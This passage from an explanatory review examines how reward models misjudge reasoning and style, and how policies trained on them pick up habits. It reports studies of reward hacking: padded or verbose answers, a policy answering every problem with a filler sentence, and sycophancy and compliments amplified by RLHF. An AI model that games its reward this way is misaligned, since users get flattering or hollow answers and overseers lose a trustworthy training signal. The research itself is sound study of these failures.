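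Compared with other wrong programs, the wrong programs at the top were about 13% longer, more likely to run without syntax errors and more likely to include a description of the function. The tail excess also depended on which model wrote the code. For Eurus-RM-7B, it was 13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the other five pairs also changed sign between policies. A developer therefore can't rely on a test that used another policy's answers.

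These six failures would have shown up in ordinary ranking accuracy. The reward models ordered between 38.7% and 53.7% of the relevant pairs correctly, so most did no better than a coin toss. Gui and colleagues checked this by splitting the prompts of each pair into two halves and using one half to predict whether limiting N would help on the other. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and plain ranking accuracy had 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped gets a higher risk estimate than one where it didn't.) A measure of how widely the top scores were spread, which needs no labels, did worse than guessing, at 0.355.

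The theory shows that a reward model with high accuracy can have a bad tail, and one simulation produced such a model, with an accuracy of 83%. None of the real reward models combined high accuracy with a bad tail. Tail excess has the practical advantage of showing which values of N are at risk.

The simplest use of that information is to cap N, the number of answers generated. If the tail excess on the first half of the prompts was negative, the researchers limited N to the value that had worked best there, and otherwise left it at 32. On the other half, this improved correctness by 9.2 points for the six failing pairs and by 0.9 points on average over all 65. Soft best-of-N, which picks an answer at random but favours higher scores, gained 9.2 and 0.7 points. The cap is thus no more effective than soft best-of-N with all 32 answers, but it avoids generating most of them. Khalaf and colleagues'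 HedgeTune sets the strength of either method using a sample of answers of known quality.

Six failures in 65 may understate how common bad tails are, because the test could detect only some of them. A set of 32 answers has a 27% chance of including even one from the top 1%, so a fault confined to that region would have gone almost unnoticed. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set can rule out a decline at larger N. They tested up to N = 256 on two sets of mathematics problems with four reward models and found no clear decline in any of the eight combinations. A decline appeared only when they gave one reward model the answer without the question, in a format that presented the answer as the user's message. It disappeared when they restored the normal format and left the question blank, so the format is a more likely cause than the missing question.

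Other recent work finds the decline more readily. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that the performance of standard best-of-N rises and then falls as N grows, and proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in robot control, where larger N increasingly favoured actions with overly optimistic predicted scores.

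The PPE answers came from four models released in 2024, and every task had answers that a program could check. Reinforcement learning also moves a policy much further than best-of-32 does, with KL divergences of up to about 100 in Bai and colleagues' runs, compared with about 2.5. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by divergence, but a policy that has moved so far writes answers that its starting version would almost never have produced, and that no sample of 32 or 256 would contain. The low failure rate in PPE is therefore reassuring for developers who choose among a few dozen answers to checkable questions, but it is weak evidence about the top scores that a policy reaches through training.

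## Whether reward models can tell sound reasoning from unsound

All six tail failures that Gui and colleagues found involved short Python programs, where, as in mathematics, one wrong line can spoil an answer that otherwise looks good. Here are three solutions to the coat question:

- V: "A quarter of 40 is 10. Subtracting 10 from 40 leaves 30. The coat costs 30 euros."
- W: "A quarter of 40 is 15. Subtracting 15 from 40 leaves 25. The coat costs 25 euros."
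- X: "Subtracting 25 from 40 leaves 15. Doubling 15 gives 30. The coat costs 30 euros."

The three answers have about the same length, layout and confidence, but only V is sound. A program that checks the final price would reject W and accept X, even though X's method gives the wrong price for every coat that doesn't cost 40 euros. A reward model that can judge reasoning should score V above both.

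Solutions like X seem to occur in practice. *Cliff* (2026) describes a training method in which a teacher model judges the reasoning in mathematical solutions. The teacher's judgments agreed with an automatic check of the final answer 85 to 90% of the time, but it rejected a noticeable share of the solutions that passed the check. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since a weaker teacher agreed with the check less often.

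### Scoring the answer, the steps or a written assessment

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. For problems with checkable answers, developers often train it on solutions labelled right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0) instead of on comparisons. They minimise

−z ln r − (1 − z) ln(1 − r),

where r is the score, between 0 and 1. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, interpret r as the probability that the solution is correct given the question. This loss ties all questions to a common scale, so the scores lack the arbitrary offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves between prompts.

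A process reward model scores each step given the question and the earlier steps, and a rule then combines the step scores into one number. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. They use the lowest score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which looks for the first wrong step. If the three steps of W scored 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the last score would be 0.9, the lowest 0.2 and the average 0.63.

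Padding a solution with high-scoring steps can raise its average score. Ten pointless restatements scoring 0.9 each would raise W's average to 0.84 but leave its lowest score at 0.2. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested such manipulations on five models and found that the models had different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and a DeepSeek model were the most vulnerable to changes in the number of steps. Even when padding doesn't raise scores, it can make them less reliable. In one test, it lowered the average score by 0.027 and the correlation between score and correctness by 0.128.

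A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict, usually on which of two answers is better. It could therefore calculate the coat's price itself and look for the mistaken step in W.

### Correct content against attractive style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied correctness and style separately. For mathematics, they had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times and kept one right and one wrong solution, so a reward model couldn't pick the right one by recognising a stronger model's style. For general chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. GPT-4o also produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. In mathematics, right and wrong solutions averaged 319 and 321 tokens in the short style and 720 each with Markdown.

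Three right and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt. In the three easy ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the three normal ones, the styles match, and in the three hard ones, the wrong answer is more elaborate. The table gives accuracy for four of the nearly 40 models tested, with random guessing at 50%:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mathematics, all levels | Code, all levels |
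|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 59.8% | 59.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2% | 70.2% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 52.3% | 49.6% |

Skywork had the highest average, but its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. It usually scored a wrong solution in a more elaborate style above a correct, plainer one. SOLAR had the opposite bias and was most accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one.

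The easy and hard figures give a rough idea of how much style counts. Suppose that correctness and style each add a fixed amount to the score and that the rest is bell-shaped noise. Skywork's figures then imply that a more elaborate style is worth about 1.15 times as much as being right. For Nemotron, the ratio is about 0.7. (This is crude, because the figures average over four subject areas, and in the safety area nearly all the models did well.)

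Most of the top 20 models got only 65 to 75% right even when the answers matched in style, so style isn't the only difficulty. In one example, a correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer would have about a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong answer, and the longer wrong answer would have a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

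Nemotron also scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should keep style out of the correctness score. Correctness scores differed clearly between right and wrong answers only in the safety area, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Liu and colleagues say the benchmark correlates strongly with the quality of trained policies. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but it was based on only four reward models and was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

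### What happens when the question or a step changes

Another approach is to alter what the reward model reads and see whether its choices get worse. Xu and colleagues did this with models trained to predict correctness. They removed the question, swapped it for another, or cut away half of the solution, then used the resulting scores for best-of-N. These are the average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems, with a process reward model choosing for the Qwen policy and an outcome reward model for the Llama policy:

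| What the reward model read | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, N = 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one answer, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Full solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.5% | 32.6% |
| Another question and full solution | 64.7% | 24.0% |

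Without the question in its input, the reward model kept nearly all of its benefit for the Qwen policy and about 70% for the Llama policy. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question.

The reward models may be checking the reasoning even without the question. A solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so a careful reader could often reconstruct the problem from the solution and check the arithmetic. When the question was included, it did affect the scores. Replacing its numbers with random ones changed them more than removing it did, especially on school problems, as it should when the solution no longer fits the question. Without the question, a model would not notice that a flawless solution answers the wrong problem, such as one that takes 15% off the coat. But none of these tests puts an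 error into a step of a solution.

Tiwari and colleagues did break steps. Their PRM-BiasBench takes solutions from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, and changes each in one of eight ways. Four changes affect only the wording and four damage the logic or the match between question and solution. GPT-4o made the changes and checked them, and the researchers inspected the cases with large score changes. The table shows the average change in score for five of the eight, on a scale from 0 to 1:

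| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models almost ignored wording, unlike most of the models on RM-Bench. Their response to damaged logic was less reliable. Qwen's score fell by almost 1 for many solutions with an added assumption but hardly moved for others, and Skywork's usually fell only a little. (The paper's accounts of swapped questions conflict. The text has Skywork catching them and Qwen missing them, but the average drop is larger for Qwen.)

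Tiwari and colleagues go too far in the case of Qwen when they take these gaps as evidence that the models detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. Qwen's average drops of about 0.8 came from changes that left the writing fluent. Skywork's small drop may also be justified. In the paper's example, the added text reads "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", and the calculation then continues as before. An assumption like this is a flaw in the argument but may leave the final answer right, so a model that estimates the chance of a correct answer could reasonably lower its score only a little. Such a model, like the check that accepts solution X, measures something other than soundness.

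### Training against step scores

The two process reward models did much worse as training signals. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3 or 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, but accuracy fell to zero as the policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

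The scoring rule helps explain this. If a solution's score is the lowest score among its steps, adding steps can never raise the score, and a single sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains nothing to mark wrong.

The Skywork policy kept writing elaborate solutions. To find out how much of its gain came from style, the researchers had its answers to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%. The policy could solve so few of the problems that the remaining 57% hardly reflected better reasoning either.

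This was a severe test because a model of that size solves almost no AIME problems, so there were few correct solutions for even a perfect reward model to reinforce. The experiment shows that these scores can rise without any gain in correctness, but not how often this would happen on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

### Reward models against majority voting

A reward model that can judge reasoning should choose better than a method that doesn't look at the reasoning at all. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is such a method. It draws N solutions and returns the most common final answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, compared it with best-of-N on 500 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy and 128 solutions to each problem. They grouped the problems by how often the policy solved them in ten attempts:

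| Difficulty for the policy | Problems | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

On the second-easiest group, the process reward model rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers that a simple vote would have selected, but on the hardest group it selected four times as many correct answers as the vote did.

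Part of this pattern follows from how the problems were grouped. If the policy usually solves a problem, the majority answer is nearly always right, so other methods can hardly do better. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the difficulty labels that came with the problems. Voting still did best on the easiest level, with 93% against 86% for the outcome model and 79% for the process model. On the hardest level, voting got 37%, the outcome model 38% and the process model 46%. The overall result also depends on the problem set. On school mathematics, the process model beat voting by 87.8% to 83.2%.

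Best-of-N can fail on easy problems because a single wrong solution can win. If 120 of 128 solutions are right, the reward model still has to score at least one of them above all eight wrong ones, whereas majority voting picks the right answer because 120 solutions share it. For most problems, the highest-scoring wrong solution had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. Common wrong answers rarely scored highest, although they had more chances to. Li and colleagues suggest that rare answers lie outside the reward model's training data. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's solutions more varied, also hurt best-of-N but had little effect on voting.

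Adding up the scores of all the solutions with the same final answer prevents one high-scoring wrong solution from outweighing dozens of moderate ones. Over five runs with the process reward model, this raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 68.6%, which suggests that rare wrong answers were not the whole problem. The full method, which also generates new solutions from the opening steps of promising ones, reached 76.8%. Tests without individual components suggest that generating new solutions contributed more than adding up scores.

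### A wrong solution at the 99.8th percentile

*From Curiosity to Caution* examines one such choice closely. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. David does 100 pounds and Raymond does 200, so the answer is 100 pounds.

One solution defines x as the amount of laundry David does and correctly finds that x is 100. It then states that Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but writes this as half of x, which gives 50. The difference comes out as −50, and the solution justifies at some length taking the absolute value, which gives the wrong answer, 50. The solution has numbered steps and named variables. The reward model put it at the 99.8th percentile.

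The proposed remedy is a penalty for unfamiliar answers. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, which the policy itself has written to training questions. The predictor should do well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones. If T is the reward model's representation of an answer and P is the predictor's attempt to reproduce it, the adjusted score is

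score − λ × (distance between P and T)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-N then picks the highest adjusted score. With the penalty, the laundry solution fell to 996th of 1,000.

The solution probably fell in rank for the wrong reason, though. The prompt had asked for the final number after a particular marker, which the solution left out. The researchers think the penalty reacted to this omission, and nothing suggests that it reacted to the confusion between Sarah's laundry and David's. A solution with the same mistake in the requested format might have kept its high rank, and a sound solution in an unusual format could lose its rank.

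The penalty still worked well on average. The researchers drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the predictor only on school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

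On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer most typical of the policy gave the best results. Majority voting is similar because it also favours what the policy usually writes. Some of the gains may have nothing to do with reasoning. If the marking program can't find a number that lacks the requested format, a preference for familiar formatting will raise measured accuracy by itself.

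The method depends on what the reward model has learned. When the predictor was trained to match a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a simple one, apparently because it could also reproduce the representations of unusual answers.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Generative reward models output reasons along with their verdicts, so researchers can check both. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a dataset in which people had explained their choices between two answers. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points and kept the cases with three to seven points. A judge model then chose an answer and listed five reasons. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the human ones, using each reason at most once. Their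 measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

In one case, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B because A left out the name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, although B omitted a required phrase. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, identified three of these four points. o3-mini identified none of them and instead listed as strengths B's emoji, its labels and its heading, which stated that the texts were under 100 characters.

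Across 19 models, accuracy and rationale consistency usually rose together, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement, because two careful people could also give different reasons for the same choice. The ranking of models seems fairly robust, since replacing the matching model hardly changed the scores and a separate set of creative writing examples gave a similar order. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", but that term is usually reserved for models that hide their aims during training, and their evidence shows shallow judging rather than concealment.

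Training a Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward was the product of a score for the verdict and a score for the reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own assessments, which shows that a good written assessment does not guarantee that the verdict depends on it.

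The judge trained on both also produced a better policy. On creative writing prompts, that policy scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

### How models that reason before scoring compare

Wang and colleagues also collected results for different kinds of reward model on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which *AdaJudge* (2026) describes as a test of objective correctness rather than preference:

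| Model | Kind | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, mathematics | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 70.5% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | General model as judge | 72.8% | 74.3% | 51.0% | 78.8% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Trained to assess first | 83.1% | 90.3% | 75.2% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Trained to assess first | 83.9% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 78.8% |
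| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts only | Trained to assess first | 84.9% | 95.9% | 81.3% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts and reasons | Trained to assess first | 87.1% | 95.5% | 84.4% | 82.0% |

Accuracy in mathematics rose from about 60% to over 90%, so the near-random results of 2024 no longer describe the best reward models. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from writing out an assessment, because the score-only models in the comparison date from 2024 and build on older language models, and many of the figures come from different papers. WildReward, a newer score-only model, had already beaten Skywork's 74.7% on RM-Bench's middle level. The gains also don't carry over to every benchmark. RewardAnything-8B did worse than the old Skywork model on JudgeBench.

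A judge may also reach high accuracy on these mathematics problems more by solving them than by checking the solutions it is given. The wrong solutions in RM-Bench have wrong final answers, so a judge that works out the answer itself can pick the right solution without finding the faulty step. Such a judge would reject W but could still accept X.

### Why training can survive bad rewards

Some reasoning experiments suggest that these errors may matter less than they seem to. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so that right answers got 0 and wrong answers got 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Training collapsed only when they reversed half of the rewards.

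Arithmetic explains much of this. If a share p of the questions have reversed rewards, a right answer earns 1 − p on average and a wrong one earns p, a difference of 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4 the difference is 0.2, and three questions push the policy in the right direction for every two that push it in the wrong one. The difference reaches zero at p = 0.5. These errors are unrelated to the text, as was the noise that Wei and colleagues added, whereas the errors of a reward model that consistently prefers Markdown depend on the text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training tolerates random mistakes, but weak evidence that it tolerates the kind found on RM-Bench.

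Lv and colleagues prefer another explanation, that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. They tested this with a reward that ignored correctness and gave 0.025 points for each appearance of any of 40 set phrases, such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined as the policy kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason and that training mostly brought this ability out.

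They also tested real reward models on open-ended questions. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 questions. A 65% accurate reward model gave clearly worse results.

How much noise a policy can tolerate depends on what it can already do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, measured existing ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and trained two models with several kinds of reward. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and Operation is a part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench:

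| Reward for | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 76.0% |
| Random answers | 57.5% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 70.0% |
| Correct format only | 55.3% | 1.5% | 31.5% | 68.8% |

Rewarding incorrect answers improved Qwen's mathematics score by 16 points, but rewarding only the format improved it by almost as much. On the logic puzzles, where Qwen started near zero, only correct rewards produced a large gain. Llama's mathematics got worse with every faulty reward. The model in Lv and colleagues' experiment started at 5%, but Wu and colleagues measured 40.8% for a model of the same name and size, which suggests that part of the rise Lv and colleagues saw came from learning to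 present answers as the test required.

The models' existing ability explains the gains from random rewards better than prior exposure to the test problems does. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of those problems before. But neither model could complete any of the Operation problems this way, and random rewards still improved both models' results on them. If existing ability is the explanation, accurate rewards matter most for skills that the policy has yet to learn.

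## What the policy learns from faulty scores

Training can often average out random mistakes in the rewards because they favour no particular kind of answer, but consistent mistakes add up. When several answers to a prompt are about equally good, any feature that shifts the score determines which of them training reinforces, even if it is only a compliment, an apology or a particular word.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

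Suppose the policy gives only two answers to the coat question. It writes "The coat costs 30 euros" 90% of the time and "Great question! The coat costs 30 euros" 10% of the time. Both are right, but the reward model scores the second one 0.05 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap implies that 51% of people prefer the version with the compliment.

Take the simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, and let p be the current probability of the compliment. If training only subtracts the mean score, each update changes the log odds of the compliment by

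2 × step size × p(1 − p) × score gap.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which for two answers is the score gap times √(p(1 − p)). The gap cancels out, and the change becomes

2 × step size × √(p(1 − p)).

With a step size of 0.1 and no KL penalty, the compliment spreads like this:

| Updates | GRPO, any gap | Mean subtracted only, gap of 0.05 | Mean subtracted only, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
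| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 30 | 58% | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 88% | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 98% | 11% | 80% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a compliment that earns 0.05 points becomes common as fast as one that earns a full point. Without that division, the smaller bonus would need about 1,300 updates to bring the compliment to 50% of answers. Real runs are less regular because each update uses only a few answers. At the start, only 57% of groups of eight would include a compliment, and a group without one would produce no update.

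A KL penalty limits the habit if the scores keep their original size. With β at 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the compliment by exp(0.05/0.05), which raises its share from 10% to 23%. GRPO's division makes the gap between the two answers' scores at least 2, however small it was. With the same β, the odds can then grow by a factor of at least e^40, so the penalty hardly limits the habit.

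The bonus matters little while the policy still makes serious mistakes, because a wrong answer that scores 2 points lower affects the update far more. As those mistakes disappear, the remaining answers become more alike. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that late in training, reward models often give nearly identical scores to a whole group of answers.

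Random noise then makes the updates less reliable. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove that under GRPO, the squared error of a gradient estimated from K answers can't fall below an amount proportional to

noise variance / (K × reward variance).

If all the real score gaps shrink tenfold while the noise stays the same, the reward variance falls about a hundredfold, and keeping the minimum error the same takes a hundred times as many answers. But noise that changes from answer to answer has no consistent direction. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reward model adds a 0.05 bonus for a compliment. Over 100 comparisons, the bonus adds up to 5 points, about the same as the typical total of the noise. Over 10,000, the bonus reaches 500 points and the noise typically only about 50.

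Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a rule for any feature, whether or not the answers are tied. If a share p of the starting policy's answers has the feature and the KL penalty is strong, training changes that share by approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β.

A feature therefore spreads if the answers that have it score higher on average, even if it doesn't cause the higher scores. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for anything the policy almost never or almost always writes, so the features that spread are usually ones the policy already writes occasionally.

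With a weaker penalty, the policy can favor the kind of answer that has the lower average score. Suppose half of the policy's answers initially agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. All the corrections score 0.5. Of the answers that agree, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, so their average is 0.05. At β = 2, the best policy agrees 46% of the time, so it still favors corrections. At β = 1, it agrees 60% of the time, because the answers that score 5 have grown from 0.5% of all its answers to 36%.

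### Tracing a habit to its source

A policy's habit is easier to notice than to trace to its source. The reward model may have learned a preference that people don't have, or people may have preferred answers with that habit when they compared them. The reward may also not have come from a learned reward model. The clearest test is to change the reward model and keep the policy, prompts and training method the same.

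Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", but the cause remains uncertain. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, decoding algorithm or raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons of models were consistent with RLHF playing a role, but they did not identify it as the cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests that RLHF may also contribute to a sentence pattern in which a writer corrects a word to a stronger one ("good, indeed excellent"), and acknowledges that this is an inference. It compares human writing with the output of finished models, not models before and after preference training.

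### Goblins in ChatGPT

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

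The rise was much bigger with GPT-5.4, and it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning runs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

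OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. Fine-tuning could spread the words further. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for the next round of training, so the next model can learn a rewarded tic from them and use it even more often. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also suspiciously common. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

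OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company gave the version in Codex an instruction against the habit.

Comparing answers to the same task gives good evidence that the reward favoured answers with creature words. It doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive and doesn't show how large the difference was. Retraining the same model without the reward would be a stronger test than the ones OpenAI describes.

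The evidence that the habit spread to other prompts is also mixed. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* lists how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default personality, and fell with Efficient and Professional. If the habit had carried over fully, the default personality should have shown a much larger rise. However, the two releases differed in many ways, and the other instructions may have suppressed the habit.

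OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, a language model acting as a judge, or something else. So although the case is the best-documented example of a reward producing a habit, it isn't clear evidence about learned reward models.

A language model's own judgements can have similar effects. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to write stories. When the reward came directly from the model's own assessments, a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray symbols appeared in the text. One story has a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for" a string of punctuation marks instead of a number of years. With the paper's method, which uses comparisons between pairs of stories and a curriculum, repetition fell to 7.52. The policy and the task were the same, so the difference came from how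 the policy was rewarded and trained, although more than one part of the method changed.

### Longer answers

In their survey of reward hacking, which proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, Wang and colleagues say the most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length. They argue that when many aims are reduced to one score, length still affects the score because it is much easier to represent than a quality like concision. A policy can then raise its score by writing more.

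In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's published recipe for training reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the reward model's effect on the policy. They trained reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 comparisons, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same training recipe. With the smallest reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. Both reward models were trained on the same human choices, so the difference came from what each had learned from them.

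The two reward models scored fairly similarly on RewardBench, with 91.98 for the smaller and 95.15 for the larger. Their effects on training differed more clearly on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot answers that can be scored with style control, an adjustment that separates an answer's style from its substance. The policy trained with the small reward model scored substantially lower with style control than without it. The policy trained with the large reward model also had about 3% higher accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, while programming results differed by less than 1%.

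Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse early. The researchers tried several ways of keeping it stable and reported the best version of the policy before each collapse:

| Method, all with a small KL penalty | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token weighted equally | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Every answer weighted equally | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
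| Every answer weighted equally, rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

If every token counts equally, a long answer influences the update more than a short one. Weighting answers equally removes that advantage, and Wang and colleagues found that this helps keep answers from getting longer. The training formula can therefore contribute to long answers too, but it can't explain the difference between the two reward models, because the formula was the same for both.

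The longer run scored about 2 points higher than the shorter one on the ordinary ArenaHard measure, but 0.8 points lower with style control and 2 points lower in mathematics (last two rows). The differences are small and have no error ranges, but they suggest that the extra training mostly improved style.

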